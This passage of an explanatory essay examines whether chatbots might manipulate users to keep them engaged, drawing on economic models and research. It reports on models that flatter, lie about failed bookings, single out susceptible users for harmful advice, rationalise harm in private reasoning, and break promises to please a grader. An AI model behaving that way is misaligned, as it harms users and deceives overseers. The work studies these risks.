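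A storyteller can't produce unlimited suspense. If a reader starts out 50% sure of the answer to a question and ends up knowing the truth, the expected suspense adds up to 0.25 however the story unfolds. Ely, interviewed for the journalist Stephen Dubner's programme on the theory, *How to Create Suspense*, calls the ability to change someone's beliefs "a scarce resource". If readers like suspense spread evenly, a ten-chapter mystery should use 0.025 per chapter. After one chapter, the reader thinks the suspect is either 34% or 66% likely to be guilty. From 66%, there is a 15% chance that the next chapter reverses the reader's view, to 28%. By the last chapter, the reader is 97% sure one way or the other, with a 3% chance of being completely wrong. Marginal Revolution's *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015) quotes the general conclusion that plot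 twists should become less likely but more dramatic as a book goes on.

Some evidence supports the definition. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports that it helped to explain how much suspense people felt in an experiment with a game based on blackjack. Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019), in *Unscripted drama*, examined nearly 50,000 minute-by-minute audience figures for televised English football and found that suspense and surprise partly drove demand. The economist Joshua Tasoff and his co-authors fitted a model to the behaviour of video game players, then searched for the way of revealing information that would keep them playing longest. They estimated that this method would increase play by 43% of the gap in play between winners and losers. But other economic models predict that people would rather hear everything at once,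 because each piece of bad news hurts more than an equal piece of good news pleases. Someone waiting to hear whether a relative has cheated her may well prefer that.

Ely and colleagues study what is best for the audience, while Koh and Sanguanmoo study a platform that wants only the audience's time. They conclude that it would provide just enough suspense to keep the audience from leaving. Suppose that the pleasure of a chapter is the square root of its suspense, and that the effort of reading it subtracts 0.1. The reader's ideal book has six chapters and leaves her 0.62 better off. The platform's book has 25 chapters, each with suspense of 0.01 and pleasure of 0.1, so the pleasure only offsets the effort and she finishes no better off than if she had never opened it.

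### Confirming what the user already believes

Saeedi and colleagues also consider a platform and a user who start with different beliefs about what is probably true. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that her sister has paid none of their father's bills, and the assistant puts the chance at 30%. The assistant could promise to tell her promptly if she is right. Ruth would see an 80% chance of a quick answer, which would give her a reason to stay. By the assistant's estimate, there is only a 30% chance that it will have to give that answer and so lose her. Promising to tell her promptly if she is wrong would give her less reason to stay and, by the assistant's estimate, a higher chance of leaving early.

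Saeedi and colleagues call this "catering to the bias". It is always the best strategy if the user is more patient than the platform. The platform reveals nothing for a while, then gradually confirms the user's belief if it is true. If the belief is false, the platform reveals that only at the end. A platform that is more patient than the user caters to the bias only when their beliefs differ enough. As evidence, they cite a 2021 field experiment in which Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets they disagreed with, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. This result fits the theory, but also the simpler explanation that people click on what they agree with.

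A platform that caters in this way never confirms a false belief. It tells users welcome truths early and unwelcome ones late, and a user who understood this would become less sure of her belief each day it went unconfirmed. Ruth's assistant behaves worse, because it would keep siding with her after learning that her sister had been paying. The theory explains why a platform might delay bad news for users, but not why it would flatter them.

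### How realistic are the assumptions?

The platform in these models knows the user perfectly. It needs to, because it gives her only just enough reason to stay. If Ruth valued her time at 2.2 instead of 2, the 92.4% verdict would no longer be worth waiting for and she would leave at once. A platform that is unsure about her has to leave a margin for error. Similarly, Saeedi and colleagues find that a platform that can't see what each user believes and must tell everyone the same thing has to release information faster, though some users then leave with an incomplete answer. Knowing more about each person lets a platform release information more slowly, which supports the worry about systems that remember their users.

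Control over information matters even more. Hébert and Zhong also examine a platform that can change the user's beliefs only gradually. When there are just two possibilities, this platform can do no better than give the user her own ideal outcome. Ruth has to be 73% sure about the endings before she can be 92% sure. At 73%, more certainty isn't worth the wait to her, so she leaves and keeps the whole gain of 0.24. With three or more possibilities, the platform regains some of its power because it can tell her things that don't bring her closer to a choice. An assistant that had to share its thinking as it worked would come close to the gradual case, although some evidence, such as a bank statement showing who paid a bill, changes people's minds all at once.

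The basic models also assume that the user has only one source of information. Saeedi and colleagues summarise a 2020 paper by Jan Knoepfle in which several sources compete for one person's attention, and the person gets full information as quickly as possible. Ruth could easily ask another chatbot about the endings, but switching would be harder for her family quarrel because a new assistant would not have the months of earlier conversation about it.

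Each model also covers a single question and ends when the user acts. But people go back to sources that have helped them, so a company that wants a user to return next week has a reason to answer her quickly today. The models therefore describe how to prolong a visit better than they describe how to keep users from leaving the service.

Finally, the other models assume that the user never stays longer than she means to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a rival explanation of why people use platforms heavily and feel they gain little. In its model, an impulsive system in the user's mind sometimes takes over from the deliberate one, and a platform can keep the impulsive system in control for longer by not making the user choose. The paper gives the example of YouTube's autoplay, which starts another video unless the viewer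 intervenes. If so, a user could stay past the point where a rational one would leave, and the floor that protects her in the other models would no longer hold.

### Engaged but not content

If a platform keeps a user indifferent between staying and leaving, she is engaged but not content. She has no reason to recommend it, and any small irritation would make her leave. This differs from the original worry, in which Ruth is delighted with her assistant.

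She might still look content in a survey, because outcomes vary a lot around the average. With the 92.4% verdict, about 37% of users wait so long that they would have done better to guess at once, compared with about 12% under the verdict that is best for users. The other 63% get an accurate answer soon enough to do better than guessing, and they might rate the visit highly. They can't tell that a good enough answer was available in about a quarter of the time.

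A company that needs its users to be content has to leave them some of the benefit, but it might not have to give up much engagement. In the suspense example, the reader gains 0.62 from a book of six chapters and 0.53 from one of twelve. Doubling the length reduces her gain by only about 15%, because people usually lose little from a small departure from their ideal amount. A system that gave her twelve chapters would keep her reading for twice as long as she would have chosen, and she would still be glad she had read the book.

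## Could training produce this without anyone intending it?

The platforms in the economic models choose their strategy deliberately. Reinforcement learning could lead a chatbot to a similar strategy without anyone intending it, because training can reward approval.

If a developer rewards replies that earn a thumbs-up, training makes the model do more of whatever tends to come before one. Whether a reply earns a thumbs-up depends partly on how good it is and partly on what the user hopes for, knows and notices. Training therefore reinforces both correct answers and concealed mistakes when they earn a thumbs-up, without distinguishing between serving users and managing them.

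### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker, Meta, had already trained to behave safely, and placed it in four kinds of conversation:

- People with a problem such as gambling or theft told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to carry on.
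- People asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error.
- People asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- People asked political questions that gave away their own opinions.

Language models played all the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The conversations were only one or two turns long. In each round of training, the researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model. New behaviour arose only through the ordinary randomness of the model's replies.

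Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medication from work, it called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. The model agreed with extreme political views and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, so that more users made them. When a booking failed, the model often said it had succeeded, and sometimes instead asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

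That question resembles the hesitancy of Ruth's assistant. The model had learned to raise doubts about trips, regardless of whether they were bad ideas, because a user who gives up on a trip won't rate the model poorly for a failed booking.

### How the model found the vulnerable users

Many real users would give a therapist low marks for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only some of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. Notes about each user suggested whether the person was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved well with everyone else.

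A little algebra shows why a small minority is enough. Let *v* be the share of susceptible users, *G* the rating that a harmful reply gains with them, and *L* the rating that it loses with everyone else. A model that can't tell users apart benefits from harmful replies only if

*vG* > (1 − *v*)*L*

If *v* is 2%, a model that can't tell users apart benefits only when *G* is more than 49 times *L*, so the other 98% of users protect the susceptible ones. But a model that can tell them apart benefits whenever *G* is positive, however few susceptible users there are.

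The model also learned to do this when the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. It learned that rule faster than it had learned to use the hints about gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible. Another version had no notes, and both groups opened with the same messages, so the model had to work out a user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Half the users in both tests were susceptible, so the results don't show that the model could find susceptible users without useful notes if they were rare.

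### Why the remedies failed

The researchers first tried adding standard safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It improved the model's scores on public tests, however, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and exclude harmful ones from training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it stopped the lies and left the trained model steering users away from booking, which is harder to spot. This happened although the researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that hiding errors from users was deceptive. In the therapy and political conversations, the filtering removed most of the blatant cases, but the trained model still learned blatant behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

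When the researchers let the trained model reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who read that reasoning to learn the model's aims could be reassured.

The researchers did all this in a simulation, using situations where they expected problems. They acknowledge that parts of it are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. But the same problems appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rather than 8 billion. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether their answers were correct. More recently, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four artificial games with loopholes in the scoring, and found that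 the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### What happened with real users

Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the company trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. The training signal was a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot could attach to a reply, which they did for about one message in a thousand.

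The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When a new user gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's first-day replies, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people who like a chatbot are presumably more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

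Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained versions of a chatbot using this model together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with none, or about 1.28 per thousand messages compared with 1.0. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

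This version also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. When one user typed gibberish, the model repeatedly wished them a fantastic day.

The developers picked a signal because it was associated with people staying, but the resulting model readily said goodbye. This is good evidence that training on approval produces behaviour nobody intended. It also suggests that the unintended behaviour will not necessarily be whatever keeps users longest.

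### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a similar mistake is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and suspects that combining them caused the problem. The company had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. The New York Times investigation offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

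The tests missed the problem partly because no test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not made that work part of its launch process. In the A/B tests, it counted in the update's favour when users returned more often.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes address the failure directly, since the expert testers who felt something was off would now have more say.

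Another remedy is less reassuring. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should reduce flattery if people tire of it. But a system would also need a measure of satisfaction over months to learn Ruth's pattern, and she would score very well on it.

The company remained interested in user feedback after the episode. It released a less validating model, GPT-5, in August 2025, but the Times reports that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that the chief executive had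 asked for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on such signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily use.

### Models that learn to please the grader

In the cases so far, the models did not need to know what their training rewarded. A more capable model might work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards, and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

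The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, although it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. The measure was

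grader's influence = rate of broken promises if the grader rewards finishing − rate if the grader rewards honesty

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other, a difference of 16 percentage points. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, a difference of 78 points, so its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

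A similar trend appeared when the documents concerned trivial matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the models' choices between users, developers and a fictional European law changed much less. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because guessing what the grader wants is useful in every task.

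None of this involved conversation with users. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. If reward-seeking did carry over to chat, though, a model would not have to find each tactic for managing people by chance, as Williams and colleagues' model did. If it knew its grader rewarded return visits, it could draw on what it had read about suspense and reconciliation and try the most promising idea first.

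### What adjusting a dose over weeks would take

Flattery is easy to learn because it works immediately and on most people. What Ruth's assistant does is harder to learn, and training could produce it only if several conditions held at the same time.

The system needs a memory of the user in training as well as in use. A model can't learn that acting cool towards a user works after two warm evenings unless it has a record of those evenings at the time it is rewarded. Chatbots already have this memory in use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days, and found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information. It is less clear whether developers include months of a user's history in training. Meta's reward model, for instance, took in at most ten turns of one conversation.

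The model must also vary its behaviour, because training can't reward cool evenings with Ruth if the model is warm every evening. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so some variation already exists, and the booking experiment shows that training can build on it. But developers limit this. Han and colleagues penalised their model for moving too far from the one they started with, and a company that wants a consistent personality has another reason to keep the range narrow.

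There must also be enough trials. Suppose Ruth returns the next evening 60% of the time after a warm conversation and 70% of the time after a cool one. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), detecting this difference would take about 350 evenings of each kind, or nearly two years of nightly visits. If the assistant can be warm, neutral or cool each evening, there are about 4.8 million possible two-week sequences.

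A system therefore couldn't learn Ruth's pattern from Ruth alone. It would have to learn simple rules from many people with similar records, much as the matchmaking software predicted quitting from a player's last three results. That is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users, since detecting a rise from 60% to 61% takes only about 37,000 evenings of each kind. *Sam Altman's Sprint* describes ChatGPT showing users two versions of an answer to compare, millions of times a day, but each comparison concerns only that one answer.

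Finally, the reward has to span sessions. Suppose that a warm reply has an 80% chance of a thumbs-up and a cool one 60%, with the same chances of return as before. If the score is

thumbs-up + *λ* × return

where *λ* is the weight on coming back, then the warm reply scores 0.8 + 0.6*λ* and the cool one 0.6 + 0.7*λ*. The cool reply wins only when *λ* is greater than 2. With no weight on return, training would remove the coolness even if it worked perfectly.

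Rewards of this kind are difficult to use, because a user's return may have more to do with having a free evening than with anything the assistant wrote. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than heart reactions. In 2024, Williams and colleagues used a simple method to train over as many as ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce more harm than one or two steps did. They expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for long tasks improved.

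### What developers have disclosed

Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by finding something in today's session that predicts later visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) does this for a recommendation system by training a model to predict people's later activity from one day's behaviour, then using the model to choose which actions to reward. Saving items and exploring varied content in depth were good signs of later activity, while a lot of shallow browsing was often misleading. The median time before people returned was also about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. This doesn't show that longer sessions cause quicker returns, since keen users would probably stay longer and return sooner anyway.

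At least one chatbot company, Chai Research, has done something similar with its app for chatting with AI characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023), cited by Williams and colleagues, describes how the company trained a reward model on signals from users' conversations and used it to discard replies that were likely to be less engaging. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. This shows that a company can keep more users by selecting a chatbot's replies for engagement, but the method filtered replies individually, so it isn't evidence of a plan carried out over weeks.

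Larger developers have disclosed less direct uses of retention. Meta used it to choose which reaction to train on, and Han and colleagues name it as a possible future target. OpenAI used return visits to compare finished versions of GPT-4o. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measuring long-term usefulness, but none of its accounts describes rewarding a model when users come back. Choosing between a few versions can favour a model that is warmer with everybody, but it is unlikely to produce a separate rule for each kind of user unless one of the versions already has such rules.

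### Would training favour flattery instead?

A sceptic could reply that all this points to flattery. Most feedback concerns single answers, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that such ratings favour whatever feels supportive in the moment, even when a person would be better off with discomfort, uncertainty or disagreement. GPT-4o became more flattering and Meta's chatbot became more cheerful, but nobody reported that either had learned to be distant with users some of the time.

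The reply is convincing for that part of Ruth's case. Users give a conversation a lower rating when the AI system is cool toward them, so training would preserve the coolness only if the reward included later visits. No large developer is known to train on such a reward.

The rest of Ruth's case requires much less. She enjoys arguing about plots and dislikes hearing that her sister has a point. Ratings of single answers would reflect both preferences, and a model with notes about her could learn to argue with her about plots and agree with her about her sister. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did something similar, giving hard-to-hear advice to users who valued it and encouragement to those who didn't. The simulated users were crude, but the result shows that rewarding a model for approval doesn't necessarily make it equally agreeable with everyone.

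The sceptic could add that developers also train their models against manipulation. This training has an effect. According to the Times, experts found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o in conversations about mental health. But it works best on behaviour that a judge can recognise in a single conversation, and the booking experiment gives an example of behaviour that may persist despite it. A judge who read one of Ruth's arguments with the assistant about a plot would see that it was willing to disagree with her, and might well rate it higher for independence.

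## How well can AI systems read and change a particular person?

To keep Ruth content with a tailored reply, a system has to work out what she is like and how she feels, choose what to say to someone like that, and have the intended effect on her. Researchers have mostly studied the last step, usually by trying to change people's political opinions, which a system can do well while knowing very little about the person.

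### Reading traits from text

A program can easily profile someone. The software in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) inferred details about a person's identity, personality, interests, routines, relationships and goals from up to 100 of their recent ChatGPT conversations, using at most four of the user's messages from each. The study was about how users felt about these inferences, not whether they were right.

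Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested how accurately three language models could infer personality from transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models predicted how each person had answered a ten-item personality questionnaire. The highest correlation between prediction and answer was 0.27, for the item "tends to be lazy", where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. For how outgoing people were, all three models did slightly worse than chance. The models gave nearly the same scores when run again, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have thought they worked.

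More text improved the predictions up to a point. With 100 words, most correlations for the broad traits were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, the highest was 0.22, and the full interview did no better. A ten-item questionnaire is a rough measure, which limits how well anything could predict its scores, and the models tested are much weaker than current ones.

Personality scores may also be irrelevant. Ruth's assistant needs to predict what she will do after a cool reply, and the record of her visits is direct evidence of that. The model that Williams and colleagues trained identified susceptible users by their favourite colour. Poor results on personality are therefore a stronger reason to doubt a system that reasons from psychological theory than one that learns from what users did.

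### Reading a mood

Moods change during a conversation, and the text may not show it. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each hold four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model also received the person's heart rate and pupil size after each turn, along with an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

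The researchers revealed this only after the second conversation. Until then, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Over all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side 25 out of 47 times with the signals and 12 out of 46 times without them.

These large differences don't show that the model read anyone's mood. The version without signals also lacked the instruction to adapt. The version with signals asked fewer questions (68% of its replies contained one, against 92%), so it may simply have sounded more confident. Giving the model a stranger's heart rate would have helped separate these explanations.

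### Changing an opinion in one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a version of which appeared in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. 76,977 adults in the UK took part, and 19 language models tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

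A model with no instruction except to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points in about nine minutes. The researchers then measured what various changes added:

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 |
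| Selecting replies by predicted persuasiveness, developers' own models | 0.63 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift the person's view most. This increased the shift a small Llama model produced from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Developers' ordinary post-training also had an effect, with a 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training.

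Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them produce more information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Accuracy fell, however. For example, when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

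*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes a similar finding from a study by Hause Lin et al. (*Nature*, 2025). In experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, using 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly.

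When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it lost its lead over debaters they had coached for eight hours. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People also enjoyed talking to this version less and felt less understood by it, which suggests that a chatbot can make people feel understood partly by writing a lot, quickly.

Attention to the individual did not explain who was more persuasive. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

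### What knowing the person adds

Personalisation added only 0.43 points, even though the models had each person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, in their own words. In the later studies, the models could also use facts such as age, education, party and how much the issue mattered to the person. No way of using this information added as much as one point.

Some studies have found larger benefits from personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four studies by Sandra Matz and co-authors, with 1,788 participants, in which messages personalised by ChatGPT were significantly more influential than generic ones. The results may differ because these studies tested messages rather than conversations, where any model can respond to what the person has just written and so gains less from already having information about them. In *Prosocial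 Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

Some arithmetic shows when tailoring pays. Suppose facts move half of the population by 12 points and the other half by 8, while stories do the reverse. Either approach, used on everyone, averages 10 points. A system that picks the better approach for each person with probability *q* averages

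12*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 + 4*q*

If the system always picks correctly, it gains 2 points. If it sorts people by a trait estimate that correlates at 0.27 with the true trait, the best figure Zhu and colleagues found, then *q* is only about 0.59 (assuming the estimate and the trait both follow a bell curve) and the gain shrinks to 0.35 points. If facts work better on both halves, the system gains nothing by sorting people, however accurately it does so.

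Political persuasion seems close to that last case. Hackenburg and colleagues divided people into 49 overlapping groups by demographics, politics and psychology, and AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically clear in 45 of them. People may well differ more in how much they enjoy being contradicted than in how much facts persuade them, which would leave more room for tailoring in Ruth's case. The earlier experiment with affirmative and critical models found such differences, but they were small.

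People have not felt much closer to chatbots that remember them, either. In their five-day advice experiment, Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot without memory, one with summaries of earlier sessions and one with a profile from a questionnaire. Participants noticed the personalisation, but their sense of closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups. Memory also did not make a chatbot more appealing in a four-week trial, which the section on dependence describes.

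Participants in both personalised groups were initially less inclined to follow the advice. For the chatbot with memory, its other instructions may have caused this, rather than a sense that it was intrusive, because it had no earlier conversations to draw on during the first day. Personal disclosures increased faster with that chatbot. If that continued over months, such a system would gradually have more personal information to use.

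### Do manipulative techniques work?

A persuasive conversation can be honest, so these effects don't measure manipulation. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tried to examine manipulation separately, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements.

About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques. For the other half, they told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who had started on the opposite side:

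| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and investments, both versions of the model clearly beat the cards, but the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. For health, only the version told to manipulate beat the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject.

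The effects on behaviour were weaker. About 39% to 40% of people who had discussed a policy with the model agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who had read the cards. The model clearly affected what people did with money only in the investment task, where 60% to 62% staked a bonus payment on their choice, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. Results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a finding from one country may not hold in another.

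Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they hadn't. The share of replies using these techniques more than tripled, but this made no clear difference to how many people changed sides on policy. These counts are uncertain because the model that searched the conversations matched human judgements only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples.

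Users' beliefs tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on what the user was hearing from people and institutions around them. Taking Ruth's side against her sister would be similar to the latter. But these are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade.

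### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) followed people for much longer. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

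Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had gone to a vote, the covert persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Those who did encounter the argument changed their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations suggested more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up.

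Users of the modified chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the unmodified one to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages during the study, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly change someone's politics by dropping hints. It applies less well to Ruth. An assistant needs an opening to mention basic income, but it can adjust its tone in every reply. The covert chatbot also argued against what its users believed, whereas Ruth's assistant takes her side where she would most mind disagreement. Still, the covert attempt made users less willing to continue even though the researchers had designed it to be subtle, which is a warning to any company that tries this.

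### From changing opinions to keeping users

The effects of persuasion fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the later conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is a serious problem for a political campaign, but less so for an assistant that Ruth talks to most evenings, because it can renew the effect each time.

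The bigger difficulty is that the experiments did not measure whether people wanted to come back. Researchers decided when the conversations took place and paid people to have them, so participants did not have to want another one. The most effective method, supplying many facts, has no obvious connection with wanting to return. In the economic models, users even end their visit once they get a full answer.

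The technique of selecting replies would transfer more easily. A developer could train the second model to predict return visits instead of changes of opinion, which is close to what Chai Research did with its app. Judging by the evidence on persuasion, most of the gain would probably come from whatever works on nearly everyone, and knowledge of the individual would add a little.

*MERIT* (2026) presents a persuasive agent designed to learn about individuals over time. It stores its earlier dialogues with each person and keeps a library of what worked and why. In tests, the library proved as important as the stored dialogues. Ruth's assistant would need a system much like this, but the tests used invented personas and automatic scores, so they don't show that the agent would work on people.

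*Talk2AI* (2026) provides data from real people who discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. The data could show whether a model gets better at persuading someone it has talked to before. But four conversations are far too few for a system to learn a pattern like Ruth's from one person.

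## How much do chatbots flatter users and take their side in quarrels?

A chatbot can take someone's side in its first reply, without needing weeks of records. The models researchers have tested do this far more readily than strangers on the internet do.

### Four kinds of agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or side with a user beyond what the facts support. Suppose a user, Ruth, insists that her father's care costs are tax-deductible. A sycophantic assistant might agree with her by dropping its correct answer that they aren't. It might also overpraise her work by calling a weak story brilliant, or validate her conduct by telling her that ignoring her sister's messages for a month was healthy. It might take her side against her absent sister by concluding from Ruth's account alone that the sister is selfish.

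Some of these are much easier to check than others. Anyone can look up the tax rule, and other readers can judge the story. Whether Ruth should have answered the messages depends partly on values. To judge the quarrel, the assistant would need her sister's account, which it doesn't have.

A model can do well on one kind of sycophancy and badly on another. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least on a test of how far models protect a user's self-image. A model can also contradict a user and approve of their conduct in the same reply, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

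### Chatbots compared with people

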